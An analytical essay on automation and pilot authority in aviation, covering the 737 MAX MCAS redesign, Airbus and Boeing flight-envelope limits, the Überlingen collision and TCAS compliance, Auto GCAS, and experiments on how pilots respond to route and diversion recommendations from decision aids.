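Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned the software and the FAA approved new training.

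| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack data | One sensor | Compares two sensors, and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more |
| Repetition | Could start again after each correction by the pilot | Acts once for each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Strength | Repeated activations could overpower the control column | Pilots can always counter it with the column alone |
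| Pilots' knowledge | Not in manuals or training | In both, with simulator training before pilots fly the aircraft |

Boeing also fixed the message that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Because of a software error, the message had worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, so it did not work on many aircraft, including Lion Air's.

The change to the sensors makes a false activation less likely. If one happens anyway, the limits on repetition and strength make the pilot's natural reaction, pulling back, effective again, so the pilot can keep control without identifying the cause. These limits are a better safeguard than a procedure the pilot has to remember, and they would probably have saved both aircraft.

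### Who may exceed the limits

Airbus and Boeing have long disagreed about how far software should restrict a pilot. As CSET describes it, Airbus uses "hard" limits, which let the pilot manoeuvre freely within the flight envelope but not beyond it while the protection is working. Boeing prefers "soft" limits, which warn or resist the pilot but let the pilot override them. On a Boeing 777, for example, a pilot can exceed a limit by pulling harder.

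The two manufacturers' stated principles are closer than this contrast suggests. According to a summary that CSET reproduces, Airbus's automation must not work against the pilot's inputs within the normal envelope "except when absolutely necessary for safety". Boeing's principles make the pilot "the final authority for the operation of the airplane" and call for designs that fit pilots' past training and experience. Both manufacturers' software broke these principles. The Qantas aircraft was well inside its normal envelope when its computers worked against the captain's inputs. MCAS kept repeating an action that pilots had reversed, and Boeing had not told them the system existed.

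The argument for hard limits starts from the danger of a stall. A pilot who suddenly sees high ground ahead needs the steepest climb the wings can produce, but pulling too hard would stall them. Flight envelope protection lets the pilot pull the stick fully back while the software finds the limit. Otherwise the pilot has to find it by feel, under great stress. The Air France 447 crew stalled an A330 soon after the protection had switched itself off.

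US Airways flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds damaged both engines, and all 155 people survived. The flight is evidence for both sides. The NTSB found that the protection let the captain pull his stick fully back near the water without risking a stall. The same software also weakened the aircraft's response to his last pull, so the nose rose less than he commanded.

Airbus's accident statistics show fewer fatal losses of control among fly-by-wire aircraft with envelope protection than among the previous generation. These aircraft are also newer in other ways, and they include Boeing types with soft limits. The figures therefore support envelope protection in general better than they support hard limits.

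The main argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot about to hit a mountain might reasonably accept wing damage in exchange for a tighter turn. Hard limits also rely on correct data, as Qantas 72 showed. Supporters of hard limits can answer that the A330's protection failed in this way once in 28 million flight hours and killed nobody, so preventing a single fatal stall over the same period would have more than justified it. CSET warns that pilots who rely on protection may gradually lose the skills they need when it switches off.

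Neither design philosophy determines whether an override will work. Boeing favours the pilot's authority, yet 737 MAX pilots had less usable control over MCAS than the company's stated principles implied.

### What a usable override requires

To stop automation that is acting wrongly, a pilot must know that the system exists, notice that it is acting, have time to respond and have a control that prevails over it. These flights met the conditions to very different degrees:

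| Flight | Knew what was acting | Noticed the effect | Time available | Control that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, first pitch-down | No | At once | Almost none | None for about 1.8 seconds |
| Qantas 72, second pitch-down | No | At once | Under three minutes to prevent it | Off button, but no message pointed to it |
| Lion Air, day before | No | Yes | Enough | Cutout switches |
| Lion Air 610 | No | Corrected it repeatedly | About nine minutes | Cutout switches, not used |
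| Ethiopian 302 | Probably, from the warnings | Yes | Under four minutes | Cutout switches stopped MCAS but did not undo it |

The earlier Lion Air flight shows that pilots can sometimes manage without knowing a system exists, if they recognise the symptom and know which switch stops it. But this is less reliable than knowing about the system, because pilots may not make the connection, as happened when the next crew saw similar symptoms. Knowing about MCAS would have given that crew a reason to look at the trim first.

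Noticing faulty automation also requires recognising what is moving the aircraft. The captain of Lion Air 610 felt the nose drop and corrected it, but he needed to realise that one system was repeatedly pushing it down. The shaking column and disagreeing instruments suggested other problems, so an alert that named MCAS would have been more useful than another general warning.

Pilots need enough time to diagnose a fault as well as to move the controls. The Qantas captain reacted almost immediately, and the Lion Air captain kept correcting the trim for several minutes, but neither could identify the cause in flight. The three-second response that Boeing assumed would have been too slow for the first Qantas pitch-down, and it was too optimistic for a fault that looked like unreliable airspeed.

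The control itself must be stronger than the automation, keep working after the pilot lets go, and leave the pilot able to undo what the automation has already done. The electric trim on Lion Air 610 was strong enough but stopped the automation for only about five seconds at a time. The cutout switches on Ethiopian 302 kept the automation off but also disconnected the motor that the pilots needed to bring the nose back up.

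None of this software used machine learning, but the conditions should carry over to AI because they depend mainly on the pilot and the controls. Knowing what is acting would probably be harder with AI. Airbus traced the Qantas pitch-downs to a few data spikes and wrote a procedure for crews, but engineers may be unable to do the same for a learned system.

ECA and IFALPA's demand that pilots be able to override any automation that takes input from AI is therefore incomplete without a test of whether crews can do so. The test would have to use pilots who do not expect the failure, include the misleading alarms that would come with it, and run enough repetitions to show whether the override lasts. Even a perfect override would come too late for a fault that does its harm within two seconds, so safety in such cases has to come from checking the data and limiting what the software can do.

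## When the machine was right: Überlingen and automatic ground-collision avoidance

The pilots on Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX fought faulty automation, but overriding automation when it is correct can be just as deadly. On the night of 1 July 2002, an airliner and a cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner's crew had kept descending after their collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

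### How TCAS gives two aircraft opposite instructions

Airliners carry the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), the main version of the equipment that ICAO's rules call ACAS. It works independently of air traffic control. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account of the accident, describes the version in use at the time. An onboard computer sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It gets their altitude from the replies, their distance from the time each reply takes, and their direction from the antenna. Every second, it recalculates when each one will be closest and whether it will then be too close in height.

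Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a first alert, "traffic, traffic", 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach. Pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The pilot has five seconds to start a gentle climb or descent, and should then reach 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, TCAS can raise the required rate to 2,500.

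When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Neither crew sees the other's instruction. A pilot who does the opposite of an instruction therefore moves in the direction TCAS has assigned to the other aircraft, which can be more dangerous than doing nothing.

### The last 50 seconds

A Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at a right angle.

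One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a night-time habit that managers had tolerated for years. The controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation, on a different radio frequency. Maintenance work had disabled the direct phone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

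On the Tupolev, the pilot in command was an instructor in the right-hand seat. The captain he was supervising had the controls, and a copilot with no assigned duties sat behind them.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts to order a descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | Captain pushes the nose down; TCAS: "climb" | TCAS: "descend"; captain starts down about two seconds later |
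| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his order; crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent"; captain complies |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent"; controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb"; aircraft still descending | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Before the controller had finished speaking, the instructor told the captain to descend. When TCAS issued its advisory, the copilot pointed out that it said "climb". The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The captain briefly pulled back on the control column, which the BFU interprets as an adjustment to the rate of descent. Nobody had acknowledged the controller's order, so he repeated it. That ended the discussion, and the captain pushed the nose down again. Eight seconds before impact, the copilot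 again mentioned the instruction to climb.

The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advisories, and his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet and to their right. In fact it was to their left and had already left that altitude. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the conflict solved and returned his attention to the Airbus.

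In simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The Tupolev crew was therefore wrong to override its advisory and keep descending. The BFU lists this as an immediate cause, together with the controller's late instruction. Russia objected in a statement that the BFU published in its appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, arguing that the crew could not follow TCAS because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above them. But according to the recorded data, the Tupolev was at about 36,000 feet when the advisory began and did not pass 35,500 feet until about 20 seconds later.

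However, TCAS also gave the Boeing a faulty instruction. It told the crew to increase their descent while the Tupolev was also descending, which brought the aircraft closer together in height. The Boeing's captain obeyed at once. Russia argued that he could have avoided the collision, since he had heard the controller order the Tupolev to descend. The BFU thought he had probably not taken this in, because his own TCAS advisory came during the last second of the controller's first order and his copilot was only just returning from the lavatory. It judged that the Boeing's crew reacted correctly.

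### Whose instruction had priority

In 2002, ICAO's operating procedures let pilots in command use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a traffic conflict, but did not cover a disagreement between TCAS and a controller. ICAO did warn, in a mainly technical annex, that manoeuvres opposite to an advisory "must be avoided". European guidance was that pilots should follow TCAS over a controller, but it had no legal force for either aircraft.

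The Tupolev's manual was inconsistent. It prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory, but also described air traffic control and the crew's lookout as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised the manoeuvres in a simulator. The airline said its pilots had never dealt with a TCAS event in service.

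At Überlingen, the pilots had conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS, and the pilot in command stayed with the controller, who had spoken first. Accounts of the accident can make it sound as if the pilots trusted their own judgement over a computer's, but the BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already ordered a descent. The accident is therefore weak evidence that pilots distrust machines, and better evidence that final authority is of little use to a pilot who has seconds to choose between two sources and no clear rule about which is better informed.

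TCAS had better information here because it was continuously measuring the other aircraft's height and had coordinated the manoeuvre with that aircraft. The BFU agreed in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but added that he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

### New rules and new logic

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories regardless of a controller's instructions. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly. According to OPSGROUP, which publishes information for flight crews and operators, pilots must now follow an advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft. The pilot in command still has final authority under Annex 2, but the procedures now specify how to use it when there is a resolution advisory.

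Engineers also changed the software. The 2002 version could reverse its advisories if a crew flew the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at nearly the same altitude, so no reversal came. Developers had designed a modification before the accident. Eurocontrol's simulation showed that the modified TCAS would have reversed the advisories, and that the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. Version 7.1 of TCAS includes a later form of this change.

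Version 7.1 also replaced "adjust vertical speed", an advisory that pilots had misread, with "level off". The old wording meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes a case in which the pilot of a climbing Airbus A319 responded by climbing much faster and nearly collided with another aircraft.

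### How often pilots comply

Although the rule is clear, pilots have not complied with it precisely. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for Eurocontrol, used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. It measured pilots' responses in two ways.

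| Method | Correct after 8 seconds | Correct after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A: compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed | 37.9 per cent | 55.1 per cent |
| B: also allows for reaction time and the aircraft's earlier movement | 55.0 per cent | 53.7 per cent |

Method A fails some pilots who respond as expected. For example, an aircraft may be climbing at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues a "descend" advisory. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then responds with the expected force will be descending at only about 450 feet per minute after eight seconds, and will fail the test. Method B counts this pilot as compliant. It classed another 31.4 per cent as moving in the right direction after eight seconds, but too slowly.

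The harsher results received more attention. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the pilots' and air traffic controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, repeats the finding that 34 per cent of crews manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may overcount such cases. Under Method B, opposite responses to "climb" and "descend" advisories were around 5 per cent, but full compliance with these two advisories never exceeded 33 per cent under either method. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add Method B to its data-sharing programme in 2025.

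The radar data do not show why pilots failed to comply. In an earlier survey by Eurocontrol and IATA, summarised in *TCAS RA not followed*, 3,800 pilots reported that they had not followed 15 per cent of advisories and had responded to 6 per cent in the opposite direction. Their main reason for not following an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft, which accounted for 45 per cent of cases.

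Some of those overrides may have been sound, particularly in daylight. The Tupolev's crew could also see the Boeing, from about 20 kilometres away, but the aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots, and at night a pilot cannot reliably judge another aircraft's height until a few seconds before it arrives.

Pilots also get little practice. The radar study recorded 1,256 first advisories in about nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. Simulator sessions can make up for some of this. Airbus also offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews fly an advisory accurately.

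Most of the poor responses were less dangerous than the one at Überlingen. In 84 per cent of encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, so TCAS had not sent the other crew in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski found that following advisories increased the vertical distance between aircraft, but they had too few cases of badly reduced separation to reach statistically significant conclusions about them.

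### A fighter that pulls up by itself

TCAS relies on a pilot who can respond, but a fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn or may not notice the ground approaching while concentrating on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, which means flying a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012).

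The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent aircraft from flying into the ground. The software takes the aircraft's position from GPS, projects its path and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could avoid the ground, the software rolls it upright and pulls it up. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such accidents in the F-16.

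The late activation is deliberate. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots dive at targets and fly low on purpose, so an earlier recovery would interrupt normal flying and give them a reason to switch the system off. Waiting also helps separate pilots who need rescuing from those who don't, because an alert pilot would usually have pulled up by then.

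Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Auto GCAS rolled his F-16 upright and saved him. The magazine also reported an early case in which the system recovered an aircraft from a steep strafing dive "at the very last possible second".

Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* reports that the F-35's system first prompts the pilot, takes control only if the pilot does not respond, and then hands control back. Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override the system. They therefore keep final authority, but as a veto over an action already under way. They have almost no time to decide whether to use it, and a pilot who used it wrongly would probably hit the ground.

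The official counts of saves differ slightly. AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped build the system. The rescue of an unconscious pilot is hard to dispute, but a conscious pilot in a steep dive might have pulled up in time unaided. The counts also leave out false activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

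### When the pilot's check does more harm than good

In the error model, a pilot's check is worthwhile only if it removes more errors than it adds. Suppose pilots fly 5 per cent of correct TCAS advisories in the wrong direction, roughly the share of opposite responses under Method B. Even if they caught every faulty advisory, the check would reduce errors only if more than about one advisory in 21 was faulty. The radar study did not measure how often TCAS is wrong, but regulators would be unlikely to require pilots to obey it if it were wrong that often.

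The 5 per cent is only a rough value for *f*. Some opposite responses may have been justified, and others may have been misreadings rather than deliberate overrides, although a misreading is just as dangerous to the people in the other aircraft.

An unconscious pilot follows no advice, whether good or bad, so *d* and *f* are both 1. The error rate is 1 − *p* if the system only gives advice, because the pilot acts on none of the correct warnings, and *p* if the system acts by itself. Automatic action is therefore better whenever the system is right more than half the time, assuming both kinds of error do equal harm. An overloaded pilot falls somewhere between an unconscious pilot and an alert one.

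This calculation covers only the moments when the pilot is unconscious. On every other flight, an automatic system can activate falsely, and even a low rate of false activations could add up over thousands of hours. This is another reason it matters that Auto GCAS activates late, only when doing nothing would probably be fatal.

Both systems also have a narrow task that engineers can define and test in advance. TCAS keeps aircraft apart in height, and Auto GCAS keeps one aircraft off the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Auto GCAS made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours during one series of flight tests. A pilot can add little to either calculation in the last few seconds. On Qantas 32, by contrast, the crew had time to look at the wing and found a fuel leak, which gave them a good reason to refuse a procedure.

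### The reply from defenders of pilot authority

Defenders of pilot authority can accept much of this. IFALPA wants AI systems to present options and never a fixed outcome, yet it urges pilots to follow TCAS promptly. A TCAS resolution advisory is a single instruction, so the federation already accepts an exception for at least one conventional system. It can also point out that the pilot usually still flies the manoeuvre and may refuse if obeying would cause a stall or a collision with terrain.

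Their objection to automatic action is harder to answer. Software can act on false data, as it did when it pitched Qantas 72 down. A false activation of Auto GCAS should be less dangerous than that failure or those involving MCAS, because it would normally pull the aircraft away from the ground. But a sudden pull-up could cause a collision in close formation, and on an airliner it could injure passengers who were not wearing seat belts. The benefit would also be smaller on airliners, because their pilots do not make the hard turns that knock fighter pilots unconscious. The F-16's record alone does not justify installing the same system on airliners.

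Both systems also have limits that pilots need to know. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it gives no resolution advisories very close to the ground. Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was out of service, switched off or not installed on 1.4 per cent of European airline flights in a two-week sample. Auto GCAS could miss a new mast or building that is not on its map. These gaps are good reasons to keep pilots looking outside and to keep an override, but weaker reasons for pilots to reconsider each advisory that TCAS does issue.

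The Boeing at Überlingen is a harder case, because its crew obeyed TCAS and died. In hindsight, its captain would have done better to level off. But if crews were free to guess what each other would do, both could easily choose the same direction, which TCAS coordinates its advisories to prevent. The improved reversal logic is a better remedy than crew discretion, because it changes both crews' instructions together when one crew has gone the wrong way.

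## Route and diversion advice, from early planning software to AI

TCAS gives the pilot one instruction and a few seconds to follow it. Choosing a route around a storm, or an airport to land at after an engine failure, usually takes minutes and involves weather, fuel, passengers and the airline's interests. The software may lack relevant facts that the pilot often has time to think of, so the argument made by the pilots' associations should be strongest here. Two experiments, published thirty years apart, tested that argument by giving airline pilots a plausible plan with a weakness that the software did not account for.

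### A route between two thunderstorms

Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, describe an experiment for NASA and the FAA in which 30 airline pilots rerouted simulated flights to avoid bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially, according to a journal article on the same experiment, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994).

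The pilots worked at a computer that displayed routes and weather on a map of the United States. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the simplest, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival time. In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the computer found the shortest route within them. The third version had both tools and also suggested a route with no predicted turbulence or precipitation as soon as the pilot opened the case. The researchers told these pilots that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original plan or develop their own, so their final authority was explicit. The software used conventional optimisation, not machine learning.

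Each pilot worked through four cases. In the third, the aircraft had just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route, some reaching 43,000 feet, while the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer suggested an eastern route that passed between two large, severe storms and very close to another forecast area of intense weather. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, so the gap might have closed before the aircraft arrived. The computer did not account for this possibility because it treated the forecast as certain. The researchers used real weather data and had chosen the case because it exposed this flaw.

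A western route was the better choice, but the computer proposed it only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation. A pilot who asked for no turbulence or precipitation got the eastern route, which was riskier.

| Version | Chose the eastern route | Explored more than one direction in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Drawing, and search on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
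| Drawing, search and automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith and colleagues emphasise that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. They report no significance test for this difference, and the groups were so small that it amounts to four pilots against one. If the design had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The pilots' comments while they worked are more informative than the ratio because they show how the pilots arrived at the poor route.

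### Why looking at alternatives did not protect them

Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion also examined another direction, more than in either of the other groups, so they were not simply following the computer.

Several pilots made the same mistake. They noted the suggested eastern route, worked out a western one and checked it on the turbulence display. The display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, so they rejected the western route. They saw no other plausible option and went back to the eastern one. One of these pilots said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route.

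These pilots rejected the western route on a single criterion instead of comparing the two routes on everything that mattered. They then accepted the eastern route without asking what would happen if the storms grew. They checked the advice on the turbulence display, but it could not show them this because it used the same forecast as the computer. The computer had selected the eastern route because that forecast predicted no turbulence along it, so the route was bound to look good on the display.

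For this reason, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. These pilots had already examined alternatives before accepting the route, so they needed a reason to doubt the forecast rather than a design that made them look at other options.

The first case, a flight from near Portland to the Chicago area, shows where such a reason can come from. The computer's route passed close to the northern edge of a line of storms. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with the search tool chose that route, but only two of those who had to draw their own did. Six others in the drawing group stayed further north. Because they drew the route leg by leg, pilots in this group had to zoom in on a point where they could either turn south early or continue past the storm. The close-up map showed how near the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, and some of them remarked that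 the storm might move. Most pilots with the search tool looked at the finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine.

Both routes were reasonable in that case, so the extra caution made no difference to the quality of the decision. But the caution suggests that making a plan can draw a pilot's attention to a weakness that is easy to overlook in a finished one. The researchers had not predicted the effect for this flight, and they admitted that they had neglected the uncertainty in the weather when designing the case, much as the pilots with automatic suggestions did.

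### Where pilots did worse without suggestions

Making pilots draw every route would not have solved the problem. The one pilot in the drawing group who chose the eastern route from Cheyenne found it himself, by picking at each navigation point a next leg that seemed to avoid the nearest storm. He never compared the whole route with a western one, and in the debriefing he, too, said the western route was clearly better. Another pilot in this group flew east around the entire storm system, on a route that used 24 per cent more fuel than the western one.

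The computer's advantage was clearer in the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. Routes north and south of the storms were about equally long, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, compared with one of the ten who could request a search and none of those who got an automatic suggestion. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three pilots in the drawing group had not opened the wind display.

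The automatic suggestion thus reduced poor choices from four in ten to none in this case, but raised them from one in ten to four in ten on the flight from Cheyenne. If both mistakes did equal harm, an aid with these effects would be worth having even if it were wrong half the time. But the mistake it prevented here wastes eight minutes, while the one it encouraged on the Cheyenne flight risks a severe thunderstorm. If we assume, for illustration, that flying between the storms is a hundred times as bad as losing eight minutes, the aid is worth having only if it is wrong less than about once in 76 flights.

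One case had no clearly correct answer. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the northern route around an isolated storm was three minutes shorter, but the storm was drifting north. A third of the pilots took the longer southern route. The software version made no clear difference to their choice. This result supports the associations' wish to let pilots develop their own plans, because reasonable pilots can disagree about how much extra fuel to use for a wider margin.

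The pilots liked the tool, and one said approvingly that using it was "like delegating responsibility". Among the students Skitka tested, those who felt this way tended to make more commission errors.

### AI support for choosing another airport

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied diversions, in which a flight lands somewhere other than its planned destination. They tested 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, 30 of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each pilot worked alone in a simulated Airbus A320 with a decision aid on a tablet.

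The researchers built four versions of the aid and gave each to eight pilots. All four had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runway conditions, flying time and remaining fuel for each. The basic version had no AI features. The recommendation version ranked the airports after an emergency began and marked up to three as suitable. It coloured an entry yellow if the airport barely met a criterion and red if it failed one, and pilots could change the criteria.

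The continuous-support version ran throughout the flight and used the same colours to point out possible problems at nearby airports, but it never recommended an airport. When something went wrong, the pilot selected the type of emergency and the colours changed to suit it. For example, a crosswind that is harmless in normal flight might be shown in red after an engine failure. The fourth version combined continuous support with recommendations in an emergency.

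The "AI" was a formula the researchers had tuned by hand. It gave each airport a weighted score, penalizing it more for missing a criterion than rewarding it for exceeding one. The researchers argue that the formula used so many criteria that a pilot would find its ranking about as hard to trace as a neural network's output. The experiment is therefore evidence about how pilots respond to opaque advice, but it does not show how often a learned system would give bad advice.

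The first two scenarios gave the pilots little reason to distrust the aid. In the first, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva, the aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. In the second, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the aid recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected resistance because four other pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would rather fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife. But 31 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Without the comparison group, this agreement could have looked like deference to the aid.

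### The recommendation that ignored traffic

The third scenario contained the faulty recommendation. About an hour before a flight from Egypt was due to land in Hamburg, a power failure closed the airport. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other flights would also divert there, and the aid did not account for traffic. The scenario came from a pilot in an earlier study who had experienced this closure, during which Hanover filled up.

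The pilots in the focus group had thought of the traffic without prompting. The researchers had also warned the participants that the AI ignored everything not shown in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond the table.

| Version | Chose Hanover | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
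| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots given recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as pilots without AI. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test for an increase (p = 0.02), but its size is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of 0.92 to 39. The differences among the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. The results support the claim that recommendations can mislead professional pilots, but they are too weak to establish that continuous support is safer.

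The groups differ less in how many pilots thought of traffic, the missing fact. Two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer, so they were right partly by luck. Five pilots without AI thought of traffic, compared with two who had the recommendation version, and in groups of eight that difference could well be chance. Still, both of those two had set the recommendations aside and looked for options of their own.

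The pilots' associations say in their joint paper, which IFALPA hosts, that humans remain superior in knowing "what to look for". In the Hamburg scenario, most pilots without AI did look for the traffic problem, which supports the claim about what pilots know. But the scenario also suggests that a ready answer can make pilots less likely to use that knowledge.

Even without recommendations, the aid could influence the choice through its colours. The runway in Berlin was slightly wet, and the continuous-support version showed its braking conditions in red. Pilots without the colours treated the wet runway as unimportant or did not mention it. Many of those who saw red agreed that the runway was fine but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said the red was why he had considered Hanover. Unlike the faulty displays in the icing experiment, this status information was correct, but colouring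 it red made a minor problem look like a reason to go elsewhere.

The faulty choice of Hanover would probably have done less harm on a real flight than the figures suggest. When pilots in the experiment said they would ask air traffic control about traffic, the researchers told them that Hanover was running out of space. A crew heading there would probably hear the same from a controller, and a second pilot or the airline's dispatcher might raise it earlier. The six pilots who chose Hanover would not necessarily have landed at a full airport or run short of fuel.

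### Time pressure and speed

The Hamburg scenario was the least urgent of the three, and decision times did not differ between the versions. The pilots who followed the recommendation had time to question it. Like the flight from Cheyenne, this case shows that bad advice can mislead a professional who is not in an emergency.

Urgency did change how pilots used the aid. After the heart attack, they tended to check only the first airport in the table, whereas after the engine failure they usually compared several. Checking only the first airport was sensible when it was Casablanca, but if it had been a poor choice, these pilots would have been unlikely to find a better one. Zhang and colleagues did not test a faulty recommendation in an urgent scenario, so their results cannot show how many pilots would have followed one.

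Recommendations saved less time than one might expect. In the engine-failure scenario, pilots with recommendations decided an average of 85 seconds faster than those without AI, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Continuous support saved 99 seconds, and the combination saved 119. In the heart-attack scenario, the combination was 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone, which also just missed the threshold.

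According to the researchers, pilots who had only recommendations had to start checking an answer they had not expected. Many pilots with both features had already decided during normal flight to divert to Casablanca in an urgent case, so the recommendation confirmed their own plan.

Preparation was less useful when the emergency interrupted it. After the engine failure, the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, so their earlier assessment was partly out of date. Most had also prepared for an emergency that would require a quick landing, but when Hamburg closed they needed an airport that was convenient for the passengers and the airline. Continuous support may therefore help least in a complicated failure like the one on Qantas 32, where the situation changes greatly before the crew can think about where to land.

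Thirty of the 32 pilots said the aid's greatest value was a quick overview of information they normally have to collect from several places. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful.

### Would options be better than one answer?

In their December 2025 paper, ECA and IFALPA ask for AI that presents options instead of a fixed outcome. The recommendation version in the diversion experiment came close to this. It offered up to three airports, displayed the criteria behind the ranking, and let the pilot change the criteria and make the final choice. Six of the eight pilots still chose the faulty first option.

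The experiment did not compare offering three options with offering one, so a single answer might have misled even more pilots. But the result shows that a list is not enough to keep pilots from being misled. All the airports on the list came from the same formula, which ignored traffic. Seven of the eight pilots without AI went to Berlin, but the AI did not recommend it because its weather was slightly worse. A pilot could carefully compare every option on the list without learning what the formula had left out.

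Layton and colleagues proposed a different kind of list, in which the computer would display the best route on each side of a storm and the pilot would have to choose between them. They hoped this would lead pilots to ask which route would be better if the forecast was wrong. They also warned that pilots might consider only the computer's options and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that an option was poor.

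Their proposal suggests a more useful version of the associations' demand, in which the options rest on different assumptions. For the Cheyenne flight, one route could be planned for the forecast weather and another for storms that grew. The pilot could then see what the decision depended on. This would work only if the designers knew which assumption to vary, and the designers of the diversion aid would first have had to think of traffic.

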